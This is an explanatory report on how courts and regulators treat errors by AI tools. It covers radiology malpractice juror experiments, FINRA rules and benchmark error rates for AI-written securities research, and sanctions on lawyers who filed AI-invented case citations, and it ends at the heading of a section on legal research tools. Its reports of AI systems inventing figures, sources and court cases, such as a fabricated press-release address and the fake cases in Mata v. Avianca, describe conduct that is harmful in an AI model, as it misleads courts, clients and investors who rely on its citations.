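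Bernstein explains the effect of disclosure by saying that people assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect" (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*). If so, disclosing an error rate would correct jurors' false belief. The 2025 paper also suggests that hearing about one imperfect reader of scans may prime jurors to forgive another. In that case the actual rate would hardly matter, and any mention of error might be enough.

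The results could reflect either informed reasoning or priming, since both would help the radiologist. An informed juror could reason that if a tool whose all-clears are 99% reliable missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see, or that a radiologist is entitled to reject an alarm that is wrong half the time. The researchers tested only one value of each rate, so they could not separate the two explanations. They could do so by telling some participants that the false discovery rate is 50% and others that it is 5%. Primed jurors would treat the two alike, but informed jurors should blame the radiologist more when the rate is 5%, because the alarm was then much more likely to be right.

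Even a juror who takes the numbers seriously could easily misinterpret them. The 50% rate is relevant to how the radiologist should have responded to the alarm. Half of the alarms are false, so rejecting one is not careless in itself. But in the earlier example of 1,000 brain scans, an alarm raised the chance of a bleed from 5% to 50%, and a patient at that level of risk should not get t-PA until someone has looked very carefully. A juror who understood this might well be harsher on the radiologist.

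The 50% rate does not help a juror decide how visible this bleed was. By the trial, everyone knows the alarm was correct, and false alarms on other patients' scans do not make this bleed harder to see.

The 1% false omission rate is even less informative. If 10 of 1,000 patients had a bleed, a tool that never flagged anything would have a false omission rate of 1% while missing all 10. Its failure to flag a scan would be no evidence that the bleed was hard to see. To judge that, jurors would need to know what share of bleeds the tool misses, which the vignette did not give them. The fall from 50.0% to 34.0% therefore followed the disclosure of a rate that does not show whether the tool can detect bleeds.

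Both rates also depend on the mix of patients, as in the earlier specialist-ward example. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* considers a tool that looks for aneurysms, or bulges in an artery. About 90% of its alarms would be false if 2% of patients had an aneurysm, and about 42% if 20% did. A lawyer could honestly present either number. For a stroke patient, the appropriate rate comes from patients with similar symptoms, and a rate from routine scans would probably make the alarm look less trustworthy than it was.

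An AI has an advantage over an expert witness because it read the scan before anyone knew the outcome. Its result is some evidence that the bleed was detectable, so jurors may be reasonable to blame the radiologist more when the AI caught it. However, software may respond to patterns that no person could see. A blinded reading by other radiologists would test more directly whether a person could have detected the bleed.

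It is odd that the AI's population error rate worked so well when similar figures for radiology have helped defendants so little in court. Kulkarni's objection that such a figure may not apply to the specific patient is just as strong against a false discovery rate. One difference is that the participants received the AI's rates as undisputed facts, whereas a real defendant's statistics come from a paid expert. None of the five versions included the rate at which radiologists miss bleeds, so the experiment cannot show whether that rate would have influenced jurors as much.

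### From vignettes to verdicts

Real jurors see the images, hear experts for both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other before they vote. Of these, the participants received only a short instruction on the duty of care. Showing jurors the bleed would probably increase blame, for the reason Berlin gave. Cross-examination would probably weaken the effect of disclosure, because the patient's lawyer could point out that half the alarms are real.

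Deliberation could make the effects larger. If a court drew 12 jurors at random from people who had read the bleed vignette in which the AI was right, at least seven would initially side with the patient about 92% of the time. If the jurors also knew about the 50% false discovery rate, that would happen about 36% of the time. A 24-point difference between individuals becomes a difference of more than 50 points between juries, at least before they start talking.

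The vignettes are realistic in that a missed finding with severe consequences is typical of paid radiology claims. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice payments in the United States, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error and 64.2% involved a severe outcome.

Other researchers have found a similar penalty for rejecting an AI's advice. In 2020, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* presented 2,000 Americans with a vignette about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with American and German adults. It also included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.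 On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, Americans gave 5.45 to a doctor who followed the AI's advice to use the standard dose and 4.74 to one who rejected it. The German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31, respectively. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, doctors who accepted the advice and doctors who rejected it received about the same rating.

This makes it less likely that the penalty is specific to brain scans or laypeople. But the doctor who rejected standard advice also departed from standard care, so part of the penalty may have nothing to do with AI. A cleaner comparison is between cases where the patient received the standard dose. Americans rated the doctor 5.45 if the AI had recommended that dose and 5.03 if it had recommended something else.

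Experiments like these could affect outcomes even if they predict verdicts poorly. Most malpractice cases settle, and Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the follow-up, said that hospitals could use the findings when deciding whether to settle and which AI products to buy (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). Grayson Baird, who also worked on it, worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because they fear the consequences of being wrong, and that patients will go through needless follow-up tests. Inexperienced radiologists may be especially prone to this. In the aneurysm study, false alarms from an AI made them significantly more likely to recommend further examinations, while very experienced readers resisted the influence.

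## Securities research: required review and no permitted error rate

Securities analysts study companies and publish reports that advise investors to buy, hold or sell the shares. A report can contain dozens of figures, and a wrong one can cost its readers money. American regulators have never set an acceptable rate of factual errors for these reports. Formally, they allow none, and they rely on a qualified person to read each report before it reaches retail investors. But an honest mistake rarely leads to a fraud case, because fraud law requires a guilty state of mind and an error that investors would care about.

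### What the rules ask of a report

Most US firms that sell securities to the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's Rule 2210 governs what firms tell the public. As FINRA (2026) summarised the rule in Regulatory Notice 26-14, communications must be fair and balanced, and a firm may not make any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading" statement. The ban does not exempt rare errors, and firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

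With some exceptions, Rule 2210 also requires a registered principal (a licensed supervisor) to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. A retail communication is one that goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. A supervisory analyst, who holds a separate qualification, can approve research reports instead.

Much of FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* deals with conflicts of interest, such as investment bankers pressing analysts to praise a client. It also requires firms to have written procedures "reasonably designed" to ensure that purported facts come from reliable information and that each rating or price target has a reasonable basis. The requirement for facts concerns their source, so an analyst who takes a wrong revenue figure from a normally dependable database may well meet it, while one who guesses the figure correctly does not.

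Analysts may send sections of a draft report to the company it covers so that the company can check the facts. Those sections cannot include the summary, the rating or the price target, and legal or compliance staff at the analyst's firm must receive the full draft first. If the analyst later wants to change the rating, those staff must authorise the change in writing. These rules let the company correct factual errors but give it little chance to dispute the analyst's opinion.

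Once a firm has rated a company for a year, its reports on that company must also include a chart of the share price marked with the firm's past ratings and price targets. The committee that approves an analyst's pay must consider how well the recommended shares performed. Rule 2241 does not require anyone to count factual errors, so readers can check an analyst's past forecasts but have no comparable record of factual mistakes.

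The duty is lighter for research from outside the firm. A principal or supervisory analyst normally has to approve it, but the firm only has to catch false statements that are apparent from reading the report or that conflict with information it already has. If the provider is fully independent, the firm need not check for false statements, though it still may not distribute research it has reason to know is unreliable. A firm that drafts its own reports with an AI tool probably cannot use this lighter standard, since FINRA holds firms responsible for what their tools produce. A firm that distributes finished reports from an AI research company might be able to.

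The SEC adopted Regulation AC (Analyst Certification) in 2003, after investigators found analysts recommending shares that they disparaged in private. Each report must include the analyst's certification that it accurately reflects their personal views, and must disclose whether any of their pay is tied to those views. The certification can therefore be true even if the report contains many wrong numbers. Conversely, an analyst who signs an AI-written report without forming a view of the company could be making a false certification even if every number is right.

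### Why an honest error is seldom fraud

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), customers of a brokerage sued its auditors for carelessly failing to discover that the brokerage's president was stealing from customers. The Supreme Court held that the customers had to prove an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, not just carelessness. It left open whether recklessness would be enough. Federal appeals courts have since accepted recklessness, and many define it as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates an obvious danger of misleading investors.

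An analyst who checks a draft in the normal way and misses one wrong figure is at most careless, but one who knows that a tool often invents figures and publishes its drafts unread is much closer to reckless. The tool's error rate could therefore be important evidence in a fraud case, because it would help show what risk the analyst knew about.

Regulators can bring other cases with less proof. The Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that the SEC can rely on negligence under parts of another anti-fraud statute, section 17(a) of the Securities Act. FINRA can discipline a firm for a misleading report without proving intent. Investors generally cannot sue over a breach of FINRA's rules, so these cases lead mainly to regulatory penalties.

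### Materiality and the 5% rule of thumb

A false statement must also be material to count as fraud. Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important because it would significantly change the overall mix of information available. A report that gives the wrong founding year for a company contains a factual error, but probably not a material one, because almost nobody would trade on it.

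Accountants have long used a rule of thumb that a misstatement of less than 5% of an item, such as net income, is immaterial. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (1999), SEC staff accepted this threshold as a first step but not as a substitute for considering all the circumstances. A smaller misstatement can be material if it hides a change in a trend, turns a loss into a profit, conceals a failure to meet analysts' expectations or increases managers' pay. The bulletin concerns companies' own accounts and lacks the force of a rule, but its reasoning applies readily to research.

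Suppose a company's earnings fell from $2.02 a share to $2.00, and a research report gives the latest figure as $2.04. The error is only 2%, but it turns a decline into growth and could easily mislead an investor who buys companies with rising earnings.

The 5% figure measures the size of an error relative to the item it distorts, not how often errors happen, so it does not set an acceptable error rate. A tool that gets one figure in 100 wrong by half would rarely err, but its errors would far exceed 5%. If a tool got half its figures wrong by 1%, each error would look immaterial on its own under the rule of thumb. The SEC staff did tell companies to consider misstatements together as well as separately, which would help with the second tool.

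### FINRA's 2026 proposal

In July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop the requirement that a principal approve most retail communications before use. Each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which communications need advance approval, based on factors such as the complexity of the product, the qualifications of the preparer, and whether the communication recommends an investment. A firm that stopped approving everything in advance would have to train staff, monitor what they send out, and keep evidence of both. FINRA would still ban false and misleading statements.

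Retail research reports would still need a qualified person's review before first use. FINRA did not explain this exception at length, but Rule 2241 defines a research report partly as a communication with enough information to base an investment decision on, so an error in one is more likely to affect a trade.

The notice also describes a noncompliance rate of about 13% as "relatively low", which looks like an official tolerance for error. The rate is for fund advertisements that include the fund company's own performance rankings or comparisons with other funds. Firms must file these with FINRA at least ten business days before using them, and the proposal would let them file up to ten business days afterwards. FINRA argued that the added risk is small because of this rate, which represents 176 of 1,315 filings between 2023 and 2025.

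This is a rate of rule breaches per filing, and it is a poor measure of factual errors. FINRA staff count a filing as noncompliant for any substantive or technical violation, and commonly object to inadequate risk disclosure or a poor presentation of performance. An advertisement can fail on either ground even if all its facts are correct.

The 13% noncompliance rate is low only compared with the 24% rate for all retail communications that firms had to file before use. Those communications include 1,295 filings by firms in their first year, 889 (69%) of which were noncompliant. Without those filings, the rate for advance filings falls to about 6%. The 13% category would join ordinary fund communications, which firms already file after use and which had a somewhat lower rate of about 10%. FINRA acknowledged that investors might act on false information before anyone corrected it, and its staff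 took an average of 15 business days in 2025 to review material filed after use.

Comments on the proposal closed on September 11, 2026. FINRA does not appear to have adopted it, and the SEC would have to approve any final version. The SEC has approved a separate change to Rule 2210 that will let broker-dealers share targeted returns, according to an October article, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026). A targeted return is a forecast, so the change does not affect the ban on false statements of fact.

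### Ten thousand messages and one reviewer

Several commenters argued that AI has made document-by-document approval unworkable. The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT, 2026), which issues professional credentials, wrote that the requirement suited firms that produced a countable number of communications. It wants firms to record who validated AI-written material, and it disclosed that it would benefit from a rule that gave weight to credentials.

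Sarthak Gupta, a data scientist who works on financial models and commented in a personal capacity, went further. *Re: Regulatory Notice 26-14* (Gupta, 2026) argues that when a generative model drafts ten thousand communications, "reviewing any one of them is theater". At five minutes each, one person would need about 21 working weeks to read them all. Gupta wants firms to supervise the model instead, by testing it against the standards in Rule 2210 before use, monitoring its output, sending high-risk communications to a person and checking samples of the rest. The people who assess the model would be independent of those who use it.

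Monitoring would require "defined thresholds that trigger escalation", and such a threshold would in effect be a permitted error rate. Gupta did not suggest a number. As with the blood-typing tests, finding no errors in a sample does not rule out errors elsewhere. If a reviewer reads 300 messages chosen at random and finds no mistakes, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all its messages contain one. A batch of 10,000 could still contain nearly 100 faulty messages.

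The proposal would not solve this problem for research, because each retail report would still need a reviewer. A firm that used AI to cover thousands of small companies would have to hire many more reviewers or let the existing ones skim. Skimming would catch some errors. The text of one AI-written report assumed revenue growth of 8% a year while its own table implied 9.9%, a mismatch that a careful reader could find without opening another document. A plausible but wrong figure with a citation beside it is much harder to catch.

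### Errors in AI-written research reports

The example comes from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, by Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at JPMorganChase (2026). They collected 100 reports on 25 large American companies by analysts at two firms, labelled Firm A and Firm B. They then had four AI research tools from 2025 write equivalent reports in each firm's format. The tools included OpenAI's Deep Research running on o3 and Google's running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI models extracted the claims from each report and checked them.

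| Author of the reports | Claims confirmed | Claims unsupported (AI) or wrong (analysts) | Could not be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Google Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |
| Firm A's analysts | 75.9% | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| Firm B's analysts | 51.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The AI rows are for reports in Firm A's format. In Firm B's format, the unsupported share ranged from 10.8% for OpenAI to 45.7% for Grok.

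The checks found between two and fifteen times as many errors in the AI tools' reports as in the analysts', but the two sets of reports were checked differently. For an AI report, the checker looked at whether the cited source supported the claim. Analysts often give no citations, so for their reports a newer model searched the web for evidence for or against the claims. A true claim with a citation that did not support it therefore counted as an error only for the AI tools.

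One AI report correctly put Amazon's share count at about 10.6 billion, but the number did not appear on the page it cited. Another correctly valued Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at about $35 billion but cited a fabricated source, a press release at a web address that had never existed. Other unsupported claims were false. One report said a British investigation into Amazon closed in February 2024, but the official page it cited gave the date as November 3.

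The analysts' error rates are probably too high. The checker allowed a difference of only 1% between a reported number and the evidence, so an analyst who rounded Apple's quarterly services revenue of $26.34 billion to $26 billion would have failed. Haque and colleagues examined some of the flagged claims and found that most came from rounding or conflicting evidence. Rounding cannot explain all of them, however. Firm A or B gave CVS's 2023 operating income as $14,599 million, which is 6% above the $13,743 million in the company's own release and exceeds even the accountants' 5%.

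Firm B's three percentages add up to only about 56%. The repeated 2.32% suggests a copying error. If so, the checker would have been unable to verify about 46.6% of the claims, so the 2.3% error rate would not be very reassuring.

In the same table, OpenAI's reports have a higher share of confirmed claims than Firm A's, 86.0% against 75.9%, but this comparison is no fairer than the first. A proper human baseline would require removing the citations from both sets of reports and having the same checker assess all the claims without knowing who wrote them.

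Although the unsupported rate of 11% to 34% is a poor measure of factual error, it is a reasonable measure of how much work a firm would have to do before it could stand behind the report. Rule 2241 requires procedures to ensure that facts come from reliable information, and a claim unsupported by its own source does not meet that standard, even if it turns out to be true.

These figures exclude forecasts, where the analysts' errors were largest. Firm A's forecasts of earnings per share missed the actual result by about 28% on average, and the AI tools' forecasts missed by 27% to 39%. The rules require only that a price target have a reasonable basis.

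### Annual reports: a test that people lost

The AI tools did better on a narrower task. Jan Spörer, a doctoral student at the University of St. Gallen, wrote questions about companies' annual reports, such as what the total revenue was or which business segments the company had. In the original test, described in the university's *New Benchmark shows* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 91.6% of 2,878 questions correctly, and people answered 82.8% correctly.

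The Gemini model lost its lead when the test was revised. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, reworded the questions, corrected some of the official answers and gave the AI judge stricter instructions. The same Gemini model then scored 76.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first among twenty models with 88.4%. The human score of 82.8% was carried over from the first version.

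The 88.4% also leaves out the work of finding the relevant information in the report, which the people had to do themselves. For the models, a separate search program first picked five passages from the report, which could run to more than 700 pages. In 575 of the 2,967 questions, the passages did not contain enough information, and Spörer excluded those questions from the models' scores. Claude answered only about 12% to 13% of them correctly, so its score on the whole test would be roughly 74%, well below the human figure. A better search program would narrow the gap, and Spörer deliberately kept this one simple.

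The human figure, however, is a best case. The people worked full-time for several weeks without time pressure and were told to double-check every answer. Few analysts can work that way during earnings season.

An answer could also fail for omissions. A model had to give at least 60% of the key financial figures in the official answer, including the headline ones. Eighteen of the twenty models got a question about Unilever's business segments wrong. The official answer listed five growth areas, but the report also set out three formal reporting segments, and it is not obvious that a model should fail for giving those.

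Higher accuracy did not mean less fabrication. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked thirteenth for accuracy but had the lowest rate of unsupported statements, 0.08%, against 2.8% for people. A firm worried about invented figures and a firm worried about incomplete answers would sensibly choose different models.

### Newer systems and the share of faulty answers

More recent tools make fewer false claims, but their error rates vary widely. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of AI model and supporting software on 230 real financial requests in late 2026. It counted a claim as hallucinated if nothing the system had retrieved supported it and outside evidence contradicted it. Across the combinations, between 0.03% and 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, and between 0.9% and 47.0% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim.

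OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best result on the second measure. However, nearly 15% of its claims were true but had no support in anything it had looked up, which is the problem that Rule 2241's reliable-information test is meant to prevent. The second measure also omits errors that a system copied from a faulty source, so Zhou and colleagues caution that it is not a complete factual error rate.

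A single false claim can be material to an investor. When asked to analyse the toy company Pop Mart, the Kimi K3 model reported that the shares had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, but the data it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%.

For the person who approves research, the share of reports containing errors is a more useful measure than the error rate per claim, because approval covers the whole report. If each of 25 claims in a report independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the report has a 40% chance of containing at least one error. At the 4.7% rate that the JPMorganChase researchers recorded for Firm A's analysts, the chance is about 70%. Many of those were only rounding errors, but under a literal reading of the ban on false statements, a good share of human-written research would still be in breach.

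## Invented case citations in court filings

Courts come close to enforcing a ban on one kind of factual error, citing a case that does not exist. Lawyers support a legal point by naming an earlier decision and saying where to find it. A language model can produce a convincing name, court, date and page number for a decision that no court made.

### Mata v. Avianca and the duty to inquire

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*. In June 2023, Judge Castel, a federal judge in New York, ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty. Their client, Roberto Mata, said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, and it made them up. Schwartz normally worked in state courts and was not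 admitted to practise in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases.

The airline's lawyers soon reported that they could not find most of the cases, and in April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce them. He submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One, from *Varghese*, first described a lawsuit over a death and then one over an overbooked flight. Schwartz had searched for the full text of *Varghese* without success but did not disclose this. LoDuca and Schwartz admitted the truth in late May, after defending six fake cases for weeks.

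Castel relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under the rule, anyone who presents a filing certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports its legal contentions, to the best of the person's knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A fake opinion is not existing law. LoDuca failed to meet the standard because he made no inquiry before signing, and Schwartz because he had good reason to think the cases were fake and avoided finding out.

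Rule 11 requires the signer to check citations reasonably, not to guarantee every one. Castel had raised the issue himself, and the precedents that bound him required a judge who does so to find bad faith before imposing sanctions, so sloppy research alone would not have been enough. If the airline had asked for sanctions, unreasonable research could have been enough, but the lawyers would first have had 21 days to withdraw the filing. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had come clean soon after the airline's warning.

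### Two English cases

In June 2025 the English High Court dealt with two similar cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025). Under the judgment, lawyers who use AI for legal research have a general duty to check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it covers those who rely on a trainee's work.

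In the first case, a trainee barrister acting for a man seeking temporary housing cited five decisions that did not exist. One carried the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. The barrister also wrote that the law "requires" councils to house people awaiting a review, when the statute uses the word "may". The council's solicitor wrote twice to point out the problem, and the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed it as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

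The barrister denied using AI and never explained where the cases came from. Sharp concluded that she had either invented them deliberately or used AI and lied about it, and that either would be contempt of court. The court did not prosecute, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision, but it referred her to her regulator. It also referred the law centre's solicitor. He had not checked her citations, and Sharp found that he responded inadequately after the council's letter alerted him to the problem.

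In the second case, a solicitor in an £89.4 million claim relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One of the fake cases was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. Sharp called the solicitor's reliance on this research a "lamentable failure" to carry out the basic check, and referred him to his regulator although he had not known that the cases were fake.

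The barrister argued that her legal principles were sound and that real cases supported them. Sharp replied that this missed the point. A month earlier, a former solicitor who had cited 25 non-existent cases had made the same argument, and the judge struck out his appeal.

### Sanctions in 2026

Sharp wrote that a public rebuke would rarely be enough, and several American courts imposed heavier penalties in 2026. In July an appeal court sanctioned a lawyer over fake citations in an employment case and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). In October a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations. The judge had already imposed case-ending sanctions on him for the citations, and he had given the other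 lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

The heaviest penalty came in November, when the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases. The suspension is a poor guide to the penalty for invented citations alone, because the lawyer also owed more than $647,000 in judgments for neglecting clients, incompetent work and false statements to courts, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

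Courts do not always penalize a breach. The same month, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over one brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). Outcomes also vary in a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods kept by Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris. Of 50 entries dated November 4 to 17, 2025, 19 involved lawyers. Three of those 19 record a payment, five record no consequence, and most of the others record warnings, referrals or orders to explain.

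### Florida's rule

Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), anyone who signs a court filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on June 15, 2026, and also covers people without lawyers. After notice and a hearing, a judge can punish a false citation with anything from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal of the case. A commentator in the NY Daily Record (2026) found it surreal that such an obvious requirement had to be written down.

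Florida's wording is stricter than Rule 11 in one respect. Signers promise that there are good grounds for the document only to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, but their promise about citations has no such qualification. On a literal reading, a lawyer who checked carefully and still missed one fake citation has broken that promise, although the judge may choose not to impose a sanction.

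The court also barred local judges from requiring filers to disclose their use of AI, a requirement several judges had begun to impose. Florida now regulates errors in filings but not which tools filers use.

### Why the tool's average does not help

A low error rate per citation gives a lawyer limited protection because a brief contains many citations. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had eight ChatGPT models from 2023 to 2025 draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then checked the roughly 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or had a different name. The false citation rate fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for the best one in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation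 at the best rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. Specialist legal research tools that search real case law still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Looking up 20 cases at three minutes each takes an hour. Skipping that hour is very hard to defend under the Hand formula, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected harm from omitting it. Checking can cost money in the United States, because about a tenth of the citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected were missing from CourtListener, a free database of opinions, and commercial services can charge up to $100 a query. But a lawyer who cannot find a case can leave it out, whereas a radiologist cannot decline to report a difficult scan.

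A lookup also settles whether a cited case exists, so nobody needs an expert witness to establish the error, much as California courts need none when a surgeon leaves a sponge in a patient. In *Brady v Southend*, by contrast, specialists disagreed about what a scan showed even after everyone knew the outcome. A lawyer cannot argue, as Dr Farley did in Wisconsin, that careful colleagues miss such errors, because any colleague who had looked up the case would have failed to find it.

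Judges have to be able to rely on what lawyers tell them, and Sharp treated this as the foundation of the duty. Castel wrote that the harms of fake opinions include wasting the opponent's and the court's time and depriving the client of arguments based on real precedents. The false material can also end up in a ruling. In November 2025, Colombia's supreme court quashed an order over two false quotations, which Charlotin attributes to a judge's apparent use of AI.

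Lawyers owe this duty to the court as well as to the client, so they can breach it even if the client suffers no loss, whereas a negligence claim requires one. In this respect the sanctions resemble professional discipline. In *Ayinde*, for example, the council had already provided the accommodation before the hearing about the fake cases.

A tool's average error rate still has some relevance. Sharp described the risks of AI research as well known, and failing to check citations looks worse the better known a tool's tendency to invent cases is. A more accurate tool would not remove the duty to check, just as a talented trainee would not. In effect, courts tolerate a high error rate in the draft and almost none in the filed document, so the rate that matters is the one that remains after checking. Neither Castel nor Sharp had to judge a lawyer who looked up 19 of 20 citations and missed the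 fake one. Rule 11's reasonable-inquiry standard might excuse that lawyer, but Florida's text on its face would not.

### Misread holdings

A holding is the legal rule that a decision establishes. Competent lawyers can disagree about how far a holding reaches, and part of their job is to argue for the reading that helps the client. Courts therefore allow a lot of room for error in describing holdings. Castel noted that merely incorrect legal statements do not breach the part of Rule 11 he applied, and that an argument is frivolous only if it has no chance of success. Most of the real cases in the *Mata* filing did not support the points they were cited for either, but he mentioned this only in a footnote. He also referred to a 2013 decision in which an appeal court admonished, but did not sanction, a lawyer whose liberal use of ellipses had misrepresented a holding.

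The allowance for differing readings of a case does not cover citing a real case about something else entirely. English lawyers may advance only properly arguable points, and in the £89.4 million claim the court objected to irrelevant real cases as well as invented ones. Charlotin also lists a New York lawyer whom a court publicly censured in November 2025 over three misrepresented cases, none of them invented.

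Courts are strictest about the error that is easiest to prove, which is not necessarily the most harmful. A judge who looks up an invented case finds nothing and disregards the citation, but a quick lookup will not reveal that a filing misstates the holding of a real case, so that error may influence the decision. Liu and colleagues consider it the type of error most likely to distort legal outcomes.

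### A count of cases without a rate

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, had hoped that publicity around the first fake citations would deter other lawyers, but in May 2025 he found 116 cases from 12 countries in Charlotin's database. The count had grown to about 712 by the end of that year, with roughly 90% of the cases from 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025)). By June 4, 2026, it had reached 1,545 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026)).

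These figures cannot be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If there were 100,000 such filings, 1,545 bad ones would be about 1.5%, and if there were 10 million, about 0.015%. Florida's ban on compulsory disclosure removes one possible source for the total.

The count of bad filings is also incomplete because, with a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. It omits fakes that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before a judge commented. An entry may involve one fake case or dozens. Of the 50 November entries, 29 concerned people representing themselves, who are not subject to professional standards. The growth could come from wider use of AI, judges being quicker to suspect it, or both.

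Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 cases of invented citations involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly came from solo practices and small firms. Such firms may have poorer access to legal databases, as Schwartz's did, but the pattern could also arise because many lawyers work in them.

### Software that checks citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can catch false citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had modern language models, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written statements of what real cases had held, most of them wrong. They then had five models with access to CourtListener and the web search for the errors.

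| Type of error | Share caught by GPT-5 | Share caught by the other four models |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100.0% | 58.1–96.8% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 97.1% | 52.9–94.1% |
| The case does not support the point | 84.0% | 49.6–55.7% |
| The quotation is altered | 82.6% | 32.6–67.4% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% | 16.4–25.5% |

The models did badly on page numbers largely because free databases leave out the official pagination. The perfect score for non-existent cases deserves some caution because, judging from the percentages, the test included only about 31 of them, so GPT-5's true miss rate could be as high as about 9%. The researchers also created these fakes by changing references to implausible values, whereas the fakes in *Mata* had references that looked real.

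More than half of GPT-5's alarms (52.4%) were false. That proportion would probably be higher for ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors than the test excerpts. But false alarms are less of a problem here than in radiology, because a person with access to the case can usually check an alarm quickly.

Some of the apparent false alarms were mistakes by the people who wrote the original briefs. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, lists 17 of these mistakes. One brief cited "Plyer v. Doe" instead of *Plyler v. Doe*, and another quoted a court as writing "so theoretical and broad" when the words were "so abstract and sweeping". Another mistake was a volume number of 216 that should have been 276. The researchers could not match three further citations to a case, but were not confident that the cases did not exist.

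The list suggests that careful lawyers regularly make small slips in citing real cases, which Florida's "accurately cited" would cover if judges read it literally. It does not provide a human baseline, though, because the researchers examined only citations that GPT-5 had flagged and never counted the mistakes it missed. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that invented cases were rare before language models, and a person could hardly invent one by accident. Sharp mentions an English barrister who went to prison for 12 months, in a case that did not involve AI, for deliberately causing a fake authority to be put before a court. Even the best ChatGPT model's rate of 1.23% is high compared with a human rate that must have been close to zero.

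## Legal research tools: why tests of the same products disagree

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate American legal research, and since late 2023 both have sold AI tools that answer lawyers' questions in ordinary English. The tool first searches the company's database for relevant cases and statutes, and a language model then writes an answer from the results. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, ought to prevent most invented cases. In 2024 Stanford-led researchers reported false or unsupported material in a third of the responses from Thomson Reuters' main tool, and the company replied that the tool was about 90% accurate. Both may have reported their results honestly, because they asked the tool different questions and probably counted errors differently.

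### The Stanford test

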